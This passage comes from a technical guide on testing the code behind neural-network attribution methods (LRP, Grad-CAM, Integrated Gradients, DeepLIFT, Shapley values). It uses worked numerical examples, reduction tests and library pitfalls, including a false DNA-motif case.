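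For LRP to match Gradient×Input, the segment of the activation function in use must lie on a line through the origin. Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition as piecewise linear activations, meaning functions made of straight segments, which is slightly too broad. ReLU6, which some small image networks use, is a ReLU capped at 6. At z = 8 its output is 6 and its slope is 0, so Gradient×Input passes nothing back, while LRP passes all the relevance.

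For other activations, a user can change the gradient to match LRP. Arras and colleagues replace g(z) with z · [g(z)/z] and detach the bracket, so that automatic differentiation treats it as a constant. The model's output stays the same, but the slope becomes g(z)/z. For the neuron from the previous section, which squares its input of 3, the bracket is 9/3 = 3. Gradient×Input now gives 3 · 3 = 9 instead of 18, which matches LRP. The modified gradient is a slightly weaker reference than the plain gradient because the user writes part of it and could make the same mistake in both programs.

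**Max pooling must send all the relevance to the largest value**, as the gradient does. Suppose a pooling layer takes the larger of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 6. Gradient×Input gives all 6 to the first input, but a program that divides relevance in proportion to the values gives the inputs 4.5 and 1.5. Both conserve relevance, so only comparing individual scores would reveal the difference.

Merging batch normalisation is optional for this test. Merging does not change the function or its gradient, so LRP-0 must give the same scores before and after.

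### LRP-γ has a known rule at each end

LRP-γ adds γ times the positive part of each weight before dividing the relevance. If w⁺ is the weight when it is positive and 0 otherwise, input i of a neuron gets the share

ai · (wi + γ·wi⁺) / (sum of the same expression over all inputs)

At γ = 0 the extra term disappears and the rule becomes LRP-0. At γ = 1 positive weights count double. As γ grows, the terms without γ become negligible, and the share approaches ai·wi⁺ divided by the sum of such terms. This limit is the same as LRP-α1β0 when no input is negative.

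Here is the calculation for γ = 1 on the small network without biases:

- At the output, the contributions of 6 and −1 become 12 and −1, which sum to 11. The relevance of 5 splits into 5 · 12/11 = 5.45 for h1 and −0.45 for h2.
- At h1, the contributions of 1 and 2 become 2 and 4. The features get 1.82 and 3.64.
- At h2, the contributions of 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, which sum to 4. The features get −0.68 and 0.23.

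The totals are 1.14 and 3.86. Other values of γ give:

| γ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 4.73 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 3.86 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 3.39 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 3.34 | 5 |
| Limit (LRP-α1β0) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

*HiLRP*, which uses γ = 0.25 in most layers, points out that conservation holds for every value of γ. Checking the sum therefore cannot show whether the γ term is right.

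A test at γ = 0 doesn't check that term either, because the program multiplies it by zero. If a programmer selects the negative part of each weight by mistake, the program still returns (−1, 6) at γ = 0, and the user may conclude that it works. At γ = 1 it returns (10, −5), which also sums to 5. Comparing the program at a large γ with LRP-α1β0 reveals the error, because the program's scores approach (0, 5) instead of (1.67, 3.33).

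Some errors pass the tests at both ends of γ's range. A program that uses γ² instead of γ gives the right result at γ = 0 and approaches the right limit as γ grows. It is also right at γ = 1, because 1² = 1. But at γ = 0.25, it gives the first feature −0.52 instead of 0.27. It is therefore worth calculating the result by hand for at least one value in between, other than 1.

The large-γ comparison needs some care:

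- **How close it should get.** The scores only approach the limit. In the table, the gap for the first feature is about 0.056 at γ = 10 and a tenth of that at γ = 100. A gap that stops shrinking suggests a fault.
- **Negative logits.** As in the conservation test, a class with a positive logit is safer. With a negative one, LRP-γ can divide by zero: if the contributions are 3 and −5, the denominator is −2 + 3γ, which is zero at γ = 2/3.
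- **Biases.** The LRP-α1β0 formula in Arras and colleagues includes positive biases in the denominator, while the one in Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, has no bias term. Programs for LRP-γ can likewise multiply a positive bias by 1 + γ or leave it alone, and this determines which formula they approach. On a copy of the model without biases, the difference disappears.

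### Two versions of the γ rule

A mismatch can also occur because papers define LRP-γ differently. *HiLRP* adds γ times the positive part of the weight, as above, while Binder and colleagues add γ times the positive part of the product of weight and input. The two versions agree whenever the inputs to a layer are zero or positive. When a negative input meets a positive weight, their product is negative, so only *HiLRP* adds a γ term.

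The effect appears in the small network without biases at the input (−1, 2). The second hidden neuron is off, the first has contributions of −1 and 2, and the output is 2.

| γ | With positive weights | With positive products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 1 | (−2, 4) | (−0.67, 2.67) |
| Limit | (−2, 4) | (0, 2) |

All the pairs sum to 2. Both weights of the active hidden neuron are positive, so the version with positive weights multiplies both contributions by the same factor and γ has no effect. This version therefore never approaches LRP-α1β0, which gives (0, 2) here. A user who expects that usual limit would look for a bug in a program that implements its formula correctly.

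The version with positive weights can also divide by zero even when a neuron's weighted sum is not close to zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs −1 and −2 and weights 1 and −3. Its contributions are −1 and 6, so its weighted sum is 5. At γ = 5, the first contribution becomes −6 and the second stays at 6, so the denominator is zero.

In a plain ReLU network, the values passed between hidden layers are never negative, so the two versions can differ only in the first layer. They often do for images, because centring makes dark pixels negative. To check whether this explains a mismatch, the user can repeat the comparison on an input without negative values. If the programs then agree at several values of γ, they probably implement different definitions.

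### LRP-α1β0 and Excitation Backpropagation

Excitation Backpropagation, a method for image networks, passes a signal down from the chosen output through positive weights only. Each neuron divides its signal among its inputs in proportion to the input's value times the weight. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, state that LRP with the α1β0 rule in every layer is equivalent to Excitation Backpropagation. They give no proof, but the two formulas are the same when there are no biases and no negative inputs. Excitation Backpropagation normally starts with a signal of 1, so its scores have to be multiplied by the logit before they are compared with LRP's.

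"Every layer" includes the first, where people often use a special rule for pixels. Arras, Osman and Samek tested LRP with and without this rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. With LRP-α1β0 in every layer, an average of 80% of the relevance fell on the object the question was about, compared with 85% when they used a pixel rule in the first layer. Changing the rule in that one layer changed the results, so it would also make a reduction test fail.

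A user without an Excitation Backpropagation program can again modify the gradient. For each weighted sum z, let p be the sum of its positive contributions, plus the bias if that is positive. Arras and colleagues replace z with p · [z/p] and detach the bracket. They prove that Gradient×Input on the modified model gives the LRP-α1β0 scores. In the small network without biases, the output has z = 5 and p = 6, so the bracket is 5/6. The derivative with respect to h1 is 2 · 5/6 = 1.67. The derivative with respect to h2 is 0 because its contribution is negative. At h1, z and p are equal, so the bracket is 1 and both features have a derivative of 1.67. Multiplying by the input (1, 2) gives (1.67, 3.33).

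Another quick test needs no modified gradient. On a copy of the model without biases, replace every weight with its absolute value and use an input without negative values. All contributions are then zero or positive, so LRP-0, LRP-γ and LRP-α1β0 must all equal Gradient×Input. The small network gives (5, 6) for all of them, with an output of 11. This test helps find layers that the program skips or connects wrongly, but it can't show whether the program discards negative contributions, since there are none.

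Many users apply different LRP rules to different parts of a network. They can set every γ and ε to zero and compare the whole network with Gradient×Input, but LRP-α1β0 and the pixel rules have no setting that reduces them to LRP-0. The user has to replace those rules with LRP-0 for the comparison and test the original rules separately.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. If the noise is zero, every copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad must return the plain gradient and VarGrad must return zeros. On the small network without biases, they return (−1, 3) and (0, 0). Some versions of SmoothGrad square each gradient or multiply it by the input, so the user has to do the same to the plain gradient before comparing them.

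With the noise set to zero, VarGrad should be zero apart from rounding error. If it isn't, something else in the model is random. A likely cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons and stays on if the user forgets to put the model in evaluation mode.

The zero-noise test does not check the amount of noise. Arras, Osman and Samek define the noise's standard deviation as σ times the input's range (its largest value minus its smallest). A program that omits the range still passes at σ = 0. This error can matter in practice, because in their experiments SmoothGrad and VarGrad were very sensitive to the noise level and the number of samples.

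Tests on simple functions with known answers can show whether the code adds the right amount of noise. For f(x) = x1² + x2² at the input (1, 3), the range is 2, so σ = 0.1 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each derivative is twice the noisy feature, so VarGrad should approach 4 · 0.2² = 0.16 for both features. If the code doesn't scale the noise by the range, VarGrad approaches 0.04 instead. SmoothGrad doesn't reveal this error on the same function because the noise averages out, but it does on x1³ + x2³. The SmoothGrad score for x1 should then approach 3 · (1² + 0.2²) = 3.12, compared with 3.03 if the code doesn't scale the noise and 3 if it adds none. With 100,000 samples, the random error in this score is about 0.004.

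VarGrad programs can also differ in whether they divide by the number of samples n or by n − 1. Arras, Osman and Samek divide by n, but PyTorch's variance function divides by n − 1 by default. With 20 samples, this changes every score by about 5%.

### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in that it sets negative signals to zero when they reach an active ReLU during the backward pass. If no negative signal reaches an active ReLU, the two methods must give the same scores.

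The small network without biases doesn't meet this condition, because the output weight of h2 is −1. The gradient is (−1, 3), but Guided Backpropagation discards the signal to h2 and returns (2, 2). If the user changes that weight to +1, both methods return (5, 1). The first layer can keep its negative weight, because the signal reaches it after passing the last ReLU. In a larger network, replacing the weights above the first ReLU with their absolute values guarantees the condition, provided the user has merged any batch normalisation first.

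The test should use an input for which some neurons are inactive. Deconvnet, an older method, checks whether the backward signal is positive but not whether the ReLU is active. With the changed weight, it also returns (5, 1) at the input (1, 2), where both hidden neurons are active. At (1, 4), the second hidden neuron is inactive, so the gradient and Guided Backpropagation give (2, 2), while Deconvnet still gives (5, 1).

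Even so, a program that returns the plain gradient would pass all of these comparisons. This can happen if the program modifies ReLU modules but the model calls ReLU as a function, so the modification never runs. Testing on the original network, where the answer is (2, 2) instead of (−1, 3), reveals the fault. In a real model, the program may miss only some of the ReLUs. Arras, Osman and Samek found that modifying every ReLU, instead of only those in the convolutional layers, raised Guided Backpropagation's score on their accuracy measure by about 0.10.

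### Grad-CAM and class activation maps

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each map is a grid of values showing where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative results with zero.

An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), applies to networks that average each feature map and feed the averages into a single linear layer. It multiplies each map by that layer's weight for the chosen class and adds up the results. On such a network, the logit is

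f = w1 · (average of map 1) + w2 · (average of map 2) + … + b

Each value in map k affects the logit through an average over N positions, so the logit's derivative with respect to that value is wk/N. This derivative is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions still gives wk/N. Grad-CAM therefore equals CAM divided by N, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose two maps with two positions each, (4, 0) and (1, 3), have weights of 2 and −1. CAM gives (8 − 1, 0 − 3) = (7, −3). Grad-CAM uses weights of 1 and −0.5, which give (3.5, −1.5), or (3.5, 0) after it sets the negative value to zero. Before that step, the two values sum to 2, which is the logit without its bias. The user should compare the maps before the program enlarges them to image size and, if the program allows it, before it removes negative values, because removing them hides any errors in them.

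The program has to use the layer that feeds directly into the averaging. In the network that Arras, Osman and Samek studied, a ReLU and then batch normalisation follow the last convolution, and they tried Grad-CAM on the output of each. Using a different layer can change the map even if the rest of the code is right.

In the comparison with CAM, the gradient is the same at every position, so a program that uses only the first position's gradient instead of the average would still pass. A test of the averaging can use one map with the values (4, 2) and a linear layer that gives the two positions separate weights of 1 and 3. The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM should return (8, 4). A program that uses only the first gradient returns (4, 2), and one that skips the averaging returns (4, 6), which is Gradient×Input for that layer.

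## How are methods that compare with a baseline checked?

Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT explain how a model's output changes between a baseline x′ and the input x. Their scores should sum to f(x) − f(x′), even with all the model's biases in place. However, programs can only approximate IG's integral, so the scores from correct IG code usually don't sum to exactly this difference.

### Why Integrated Gradients scores sum to the change in output

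Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define IG by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the input. After a fraction α of the way, the point on the line is x′ + α·(x − x′). The score of feature i is

IGi = (xi − x′i) · (average of ∂f/∂xi along the line, from α = 0 to α = 1)

The exact average is an integral over α.

To prove completeness, let g(α) be the model's output at fraction α. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

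(x1 − x′1) · ∂f/∂x1 + (x2 − x′2) · ∂f/∂x2 + …

The average of this slope from α = 0 to α = 1 is the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this average also equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The proof still works for these networks, because the theorem holds on each stretch between kinks and the results add up to the total change in output. The proof fails if the output jumps. For example, a model that returns 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero on both sides of the jump, so IG gives a score of 0 even though the output changes by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. A model that rounds or thresholds its internal values can therefore fail the test even if the attribution code is correct.

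Biases need no special treatment. The extra input that represents a bias in LRP has the same value at the baseline as at the actual input, so its score is zero. For example, the small network's output bias of 0.5 raises both f(x) and f(x′) by 0.5, so it cancels in the target, f(x) − f(x′).

### Coding errors and coarse steps

In the small network, both hidden neurons stay active all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line, and a program that evaluates it at a single point gets the exact answer. Changing the second hidden bias from 1 to −0.5 gives a more demanding test:

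- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- f(x) = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5

At (1, 2), the hidden values are 4 and 0.5, and the output is 8. At the baseline (0, 0), the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the output is 2.5. The scores should therefore sum to 8 − 2.5 = 5.5.

At fraction α, the second neuron's weighted sum is 3α − 2α − 0.5 = α − 0.5, so the neuron switches on at α = 0.5. The gradient is (2, 2) on the first half of the line and (−1, 3) on the second half. The average gradient is (0.5, 2.5), and multiplying it by the differences from the baseline, 1 and 2, gives the exact IG scores, (0.5, 5).

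A program approximates the exact average by averaging over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each step. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so a baseline of zero gives Gradient×Input, which is (−1, 6) here. With m = 5, two points fall on the first half of the line and three on the second, which gives (0.2, 5.2).

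The last column below is for a faulty program that omits the final multiplication by x − x′.

| Steps | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum | Gap to 5.5 | Gap of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 0.44 | 5.04 | 5.48 | 0.02 | 2.54 |
| 125 | 0.488 | 5.008 | 5.496 | 0.004 | 2.508 |
| Exact average | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

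The correct program's gap approaches zero as the number of steps increases, while the faulty program's gap approaches 2.5. The user can therefore tell a coding error from a coarse approximation by increasing the number of steps and checking whether the gap approaches zero.

The gap doesn't always shrink smoothly. With any even number of steps, this network's gap is exactly zero, because the neuron switches on at the boundary between two steps. Trying several step counts is safer than relying on one good result.

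The gap caused by a few coding errors also shrinks as the steps get finer. If a program adds up m gradients but divides by m + 1, the gap falls from 1 at five steps to about 0.05 at 125. The program still approaches the right answer, but it needs far more steps than it should.

The sum can also be close to its expected value when the individual scores are inaccurate. At five steps, the gap of 0.1 is less than 2% of the expected sum, but the first score is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Its error of −0.3 and the second score's error of +0.2 partly cancel. A user who needs accurate scores should also check that each one stops changing as the number of steps increases.

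Testing only with a baseline of zero won't catch code that multiplies by x instead of x − x′, because the two are equal when x′ is zero. With the baseline (1, 0), the modified network's baseline output is 2, so the scores should sum to 6. The gradient is (−1, 3) along the whole line, and the correct scores are (0, 6). The faulty program returns (−1, 6), and the sum is 1 too low no matter how many steps it uses.

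### How many steps researchers use

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far off. For a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

In their 2020 CLEVR-XAI study, Arras, Osman and Samek required a relative error below 0.01, which is stricter than the 0.05 that they say the inventors of IG suggested. For each image, they increased the number of steps from 300 to 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and finally 30,000 until the error met this limit, and they discarded any image that never did. A fixed relative limit is harder to meet when the model's outputs for the input and the baseline are nearly equal. If the expected sum is 0.01, for example, a gap of 0.001 is a 10% error.

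They also took the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at the end. This midpoint rule is much more accurate on smooth functions. For f(x) = x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, ten midpoint steps give the exact score of 1, while ten right-end steps give 1.1. The advantage is smaller on ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps. On the modified small network, five midpoint steps give scores of (0.8, 4.8), which sum to 5.6, so the gap is as large as with the right-end rule. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* also lists Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with different weights. Because these rules can give different scores at a small number of steps, it is better to compare two programs at a large number.

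A baseline can pass the sum check and still be a poor choice. Arras, Osman and Samek tried a black image, the average training image and a uniform image in the average colour as baselines, and the uniform image worked best. With the black image, IG scored only 0.27 on both of their accuracy measures, although they applied the same limit on the integration error.

### Simpler methods that IG must match

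A linear model has a constant gradient, so integrated gradients (IG) gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference from the baseline. For f(x) = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with input (1, 2) and baseline (0.5, 1), the scores must be (2·0.5, −3·1) = (1, −3). They sum to −2, which matches the change in output from 2 at the baseline to 0 at the input. This test needs only one integration step and catches code that multiplies by the input instead of its difference from the baseline, since that code returns (2, −6).

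For a larger test, the user can remove the biases from a ReLU network and set the baseline to zero. IG must then equal Gradient×Input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, using the same scaling property that makes Gradient×Input scores sum to the output. If f(α·x) = α·f(x) for every positive α, the gradient at α·x is the same as the gradient at x, so the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input equals the gradient at the input. On the small network without biases, both methods give (−1, 6).

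Hesse and colleagues wanted to save computing time by using networks without biases, which need one gradient calculation instead of dozens or hundreds. Testers can use the result as a reference on a network of any size, without allowing for approximation error.

Their proof also covers functions whose output grows with a higher power of the input. If doubling the input multiplies the output by 2ᵏ, IG equals Gradient×Input divided by k. For example, x1·x2 has k = 2, so at (1, 1) Gradient×Input gives (1, 1) and IG gives (1/2, 1/2). This case is worth adding to the tests because the gradient changes along the line. A program that uses only the gradient at the input passes both the linear and ReLU tests, but returns (1, 1) here.

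A program can pass the sum check without computing IG, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, scores are also complete along other paths from the baseline to the input. On the modified small network, if a program changes x1 first and then x2, the output goes from 2.5 to 2 and then to 8. The scores are then (−0.5, 6), which also sum to 5.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, need several conditions to single out IG. One set combines completeness with linearity, a zero score for features the model ignores, and a condition involving symmetry. Comparing the program's scores with a hand-worked example, such as (0.5, 5), is a simpler way to check that it follows the straight line.

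### Captum's convergence delta

Captum can calculate the gap automatically and calls it the convergence delta. For gradient-based methods, Captum's *Base Classes* defines the delta as the sum of the scores minus the change in output. This is the conservation gap with the opposite sign, so the five-step result above has a delta of −0.1.

Captum's introductory example applies IG to a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The scores for the first of two random inputs are (−0.5922, −1.5497, −1.0067), and the deltas for both are below 0.000001 in size. The accompanying advice is to use more steps if the delta is large.

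Deltas this tiny are unlikely on users' own models. The example network has no hidden biases and the baseline is zero, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. The output biases are 1, but they cancel when the baseline's output is subtracted from the input's. IG therefore equals Gradient×Input, and the deltas contain only rounding error.

The same example also applies layer conductance, which extends IG to hidden neurons. The deltas are 0.0630 and 0.1084, both 2.0% of the expected sum, as if one step in 50 contributed nothing. The baseline may be the cause, because all the hidden sums there are exactly zero, and PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU to zero at that point. A program that includes the baseline among its points then loses part of the sum, even though the gradient is constant on the rest of the line. More steps reduce this loss.

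A small delta doesn't show that the program explained the right output. If the user selects the wrong class, Captum uses that class for both the scores and the expected change, so the two still match. The same happens if the model returns probabilities and the user wanted logits. To avoid this problem, the user can run the model separately on the input and the baseline and compute the expected change from the intended logit.

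### How DeepLIFT divides the difference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which, unlike IG, needs no integral. DeepLIFT runs the model on both the baseline and the input and records how much each neuron's value changes. It then divides the change in the output among the neurons below, layer by layer.

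For a weighted sum, input i contributes its weight times its own change. The bias is the same in both runs, so it contributes nothing. For an activation function, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio

(change in the function's output) / (change in its input)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this ratio a multiplier. Multipliers combine across layers by the chain rule, as derivatives do. The program then multiplies each feature's combined multiplier by that feature's change from the baseline.

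The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) because each step preserves the total. The contributions to a weighted sum add up to its change, and an activation function has only one input, which is assigned the whole change in the function's output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this equality summation-to-delta.

On the modified small network, the calculation goes as follows:

- The first hidden neuron's sum goes from 1 to 4, and so does its output. The multiplier is 3/3 = 1.
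- The second hidden neuron's sum goes from −0.5 to 0.5, but its output only goes from 0 to 0.5. The multiplier is 0.5/1 = 0.5.
- For x1, the combined multiplier is 2·1·1 + (−1)·0.5·3 = 0.5.
- For x2, it is 2·1·1 + (−1)·0.5·(−1) = 2.5.

Multiplying by the changes of 1 and 2 gives (0.5, 5), the same as exact IG.

DeepLIFT and IG agree for every network with one hidden layer and a linear output, whatever the activation function, provided that each activation has a single input. On the straight line from baseline to input, each hidden neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of its activation is the total change in output divided by the total change in input, which is the DeepLIFT multiplier. A network with one hidden layer and biases is therefore a good reduction test, because it tests whether the two methods agree when neurons switch on or off.

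### When DeepLIFT and IG differ

With more layers, later sums no longer have to change at a constant rate, and the two methods can give different scores. Two ways of writing the same function show this:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both versions because it depends only on the function. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first version but (2, −1) for the second. Each pair of scores sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of equivalent networks to criticise DeepLIFT for depending on how the model is written. A difference between DeepLIFT and IG on a deep network therefore doesn't prove that either program is wrong.

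*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that the two methods usually correlate strongly in practice. It also shows that DeepLIFT exactly equals LRP-0 when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and the activation functions return 0 for 0. If the activations are ReLUs, DeepLIFT also equals Gradient×Input and IG, so one test can check all four methods on the small network without biases, where each should return (−1, 6). With tanh activations, DeepLIFT still equals LRP-0 but generally differs from Gradient×Input.

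The sum property can fail when a network multiplies two changing values, as the gates in LSTM networks do. The same study illustrates this with the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At the input (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the output rises from 0 to 4. The results depend on how the program treats the product:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with the ordinary gradient for the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
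| DeepLIFT with a symmetric split of the product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exact IG | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

The ordinary gradient counts the product twice, once for each factor. The symmetric split, which recent Captum source code uses, divides the change in the product between the two factors. The scores then add up to the right total, although they still differ from IG's scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues also define a RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Captum's documentation lists only the Rescale rule as supported, so a user who compares Captum with a program that uses RevealCancel should expect different scores.

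Checking the sum also can't show whether a program correctly handles a neuron whose weighted sum doesn't change. The Rescale ratio is then 0/0, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for very small changes. For ReLU(x1 + x2) with the baseline (0, 1) and the input (1, 0), the weighted sum is 1 in both cases, so the gradient is 1 and the scores should be (1, −1). A program that wrongly sets the multiplier to zero returns (0, 0). Both pairs correctly sum to zero, so the error shows only in the individual scores. The threshold for "very small" also varies between packages. Captum's *deep lift* documentation gives a default of 10⁻¹⁰, while PyHealth, a library for health-care models, uses 10⁻⁷.

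### Activation functions that DeepLIFT software misses

To apply the Rescale rule, a program has to find every activation function in the model and replace its slope. Many programs do this by attaching code, called a hook, to each PyTorch module of a known type. As with Guided Backpropagation, hooks miss any ReLU that the model calls directly as a function, and the program uses the ordinary slope there without a warning.

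On the modified small network, a program that misses both ReLUs returns (−1, 6) instead of (0.5, 5). The sum is 5 instead of 5.5, so the check catches the fault. The check would miss it on the original network, because both neurons are active at the baseline and at the input, so the multiplier equals the slope. The test therefore needs some neurons to switch on or off between the baseline and the input.

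Captum's *FAQ* says that DeepLIFT doesn't work properly with activation functions called this way, and that a model shouldn't use the same module more than once. If a program stores one set of values per module, the second use can overwrite the values from the first. For example, take f(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x − 1) − 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3. The output rises from 0 to 3. The inner multiplier is 2/3 and the outer one is 3/4, which gives a score of 3 · 2/3 · 2 · 3/4 = 3. If both ReLUs share a module and the program uses 3/4 for both, the score becomes 3.375.

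Captum's more recent source code handles many functions that are called directly rather than through modules, including ReLU, sigmoid, GELU, max pooling and matrix multiplication. The FAQ's warning about direct calls is therefore partly out of date, but it still applies to older installations. Other libraries cover fewer functions. For example, PyHealth's DeepLIFT code supports ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. Ordinary gradients are correct for linear layers but can break the sum property for other activation functions.

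Upgrading a library can also introduce a fault. According to a bug report on GitHub, Captum changed the format of the gradients passed to its DeepLIFT rules between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0. The programmers updated the rule for most activation functions, but apparently not the one for max pooling, which then used only the first entry of the gradient tensor. A test on a network without max pooling would have missed this, so it helps to keep a small test model with every layer type in use and rerun it after each upgrade.

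### A false motif in a genomics model

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* documents a failure on a real model. Tangermeme is a library for analysing models of DNA sequences. The model in this case, BPNet, predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. It has one output for the total amount of binding and another for the binding profile, which shows how binding varies along the sequence. The code used DeepLIFT/SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, in this case 20 shuffled copies of the sequence.

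For the total, tangermeme and Captum gave the same attributions, with gaps of around 0.0000001. To explain the profile, the user first has to turn 1,000 numbers into one. The example code did this by multiplying the logits by their softmax probabilities and summing the results. This calculation is nonlinear, but neither package listed it as a nonlinear operation, so both treated it as linear and the gaps rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. After the user registered the operation with tangermeme, the gaps fell below 0.000001.

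The faulty attributions still looked plausible because they highlighted the DNA pattern, or motif, that GATA2 is known to bind, although the scores were too high. The error was more serious for a weaker version of the motif, which the faulty attributions also highlighted. That highlighting disappeared once the operation was registered, and the model's predicted profile for the sequence showed little sign of binding. A biologist relying on the faulty attributions could have concluded that the model had found a binding site.

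Comparing the two packages wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Captum returned the same wrong attributions. Captum also gave no warning, whereas tangermeme did because it checks the gap automatically. The reference page for tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function lists a default warning threshold of 0.001. The only solution the tutorial's author found in Captum was to add the operation to a dictionary in the package's own code.

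The tutorial also includes a false alarm. Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8 for the total amount of binding, even though the attributions were correct. Before calculating the delta, Captum had applied a user-supplied function that adjusts the scores for the way the model encodes DNA letters. The adjusted scores no longer have to sum to the change in output. Without the adjustment, the deltas were again close to zero, so the sum check has to come before any such processing.

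## How is Shapley value code checked?

Shapley values also divide the change in a model's output from a reference among its features. The programs that compute them run the model many times with some features present and others absent, and record how the output changes as features are added. They don't need gradients, so they also work for models without useful ones, such as decision trees.

### Definition and the sum of the scores

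The calculation starts with a value function v, which gives the model's output when only a chosen set of features is present. The simplest value function sets every absent feature to its baseline value. For the original small network, with all its biases, the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), the four outputs are:

| Features present | What the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
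| x1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| x2 | (0, 2) | 6.5 |
| Both | (1, 2) | 6.5 |

A feature's Shapley value is the change in output from adding it, averaged over all orders of adding the features. Adding x1 first changes the output by −1, and then adding x2 raises it by 6. Adding x2 first raises the output by 5, and then adding x1 changes nothing. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for x1 and 5.5 for x2.

These scores sum to 5, which is 6.5 − 1.5. The same holds for any model, because in any order a, b, c, … the intermediate outputs cancel:

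[v(a) − v(none)] + [v(a, b) − v(a)] + [v(a, b, c) − v(a, b)] + … = v(all) − v(none)

The features' contributions have this sum in every order, so their averages over orders have it too. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is the Shapley version of completeness.

Integrated Gradients gives (−1, 6) for the same network and baseline, which also sums to 5. The attributions from a faulty Shapley program that only tries the order x1, x2 sum to 5 too, so the total can't show which method ran.

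The change from adding a feature depends only on which features are already present, not on their order, so programs can go through sets instead of orders. Each set S gets the weight |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!, where d is the number of features and |S| is the size of the set. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, they are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A program that gives all sets equal weight computes the Banzhaf value instead, which gives correct results for two features but not for three. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, it returns 1/4 for each feature instead of 1/3. A test model should therefore have at least three features that interact.

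### What it means for a feature to be absent

Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Many programs use a background dataset instead of a single baseline. With interventional absence, the program fills in the absent features from each background row in turn and averages the model's outputs. With conditional absence, it averages the outputs only over cases that share the present features' values. The two methods generally give different scores unless the features are independent.

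Interventional and conditional absence give different outputs for the linear model from the previous section, f(x) = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, with the input (1, 2) and a background of two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 2). When only x1 is present, interventional absence combines x1 = 1 with both background values of x2, which gives an average output of (6 + 0)/2 = 3. Conditional absence uses only the row in which x1 is 1, which gives 0.

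| Absence | None | x1 | x2 | Both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | (1, −3) |
| Conditional | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, −1) |

Both pairs sum to −2, so the conservation test passes even if the program uses a different value function from the one the user intended.

Programs for decision trees often offer path-dependent absence as well. When the calculation reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The tree already stores these numbers, so the user doesn't have to supply any data.

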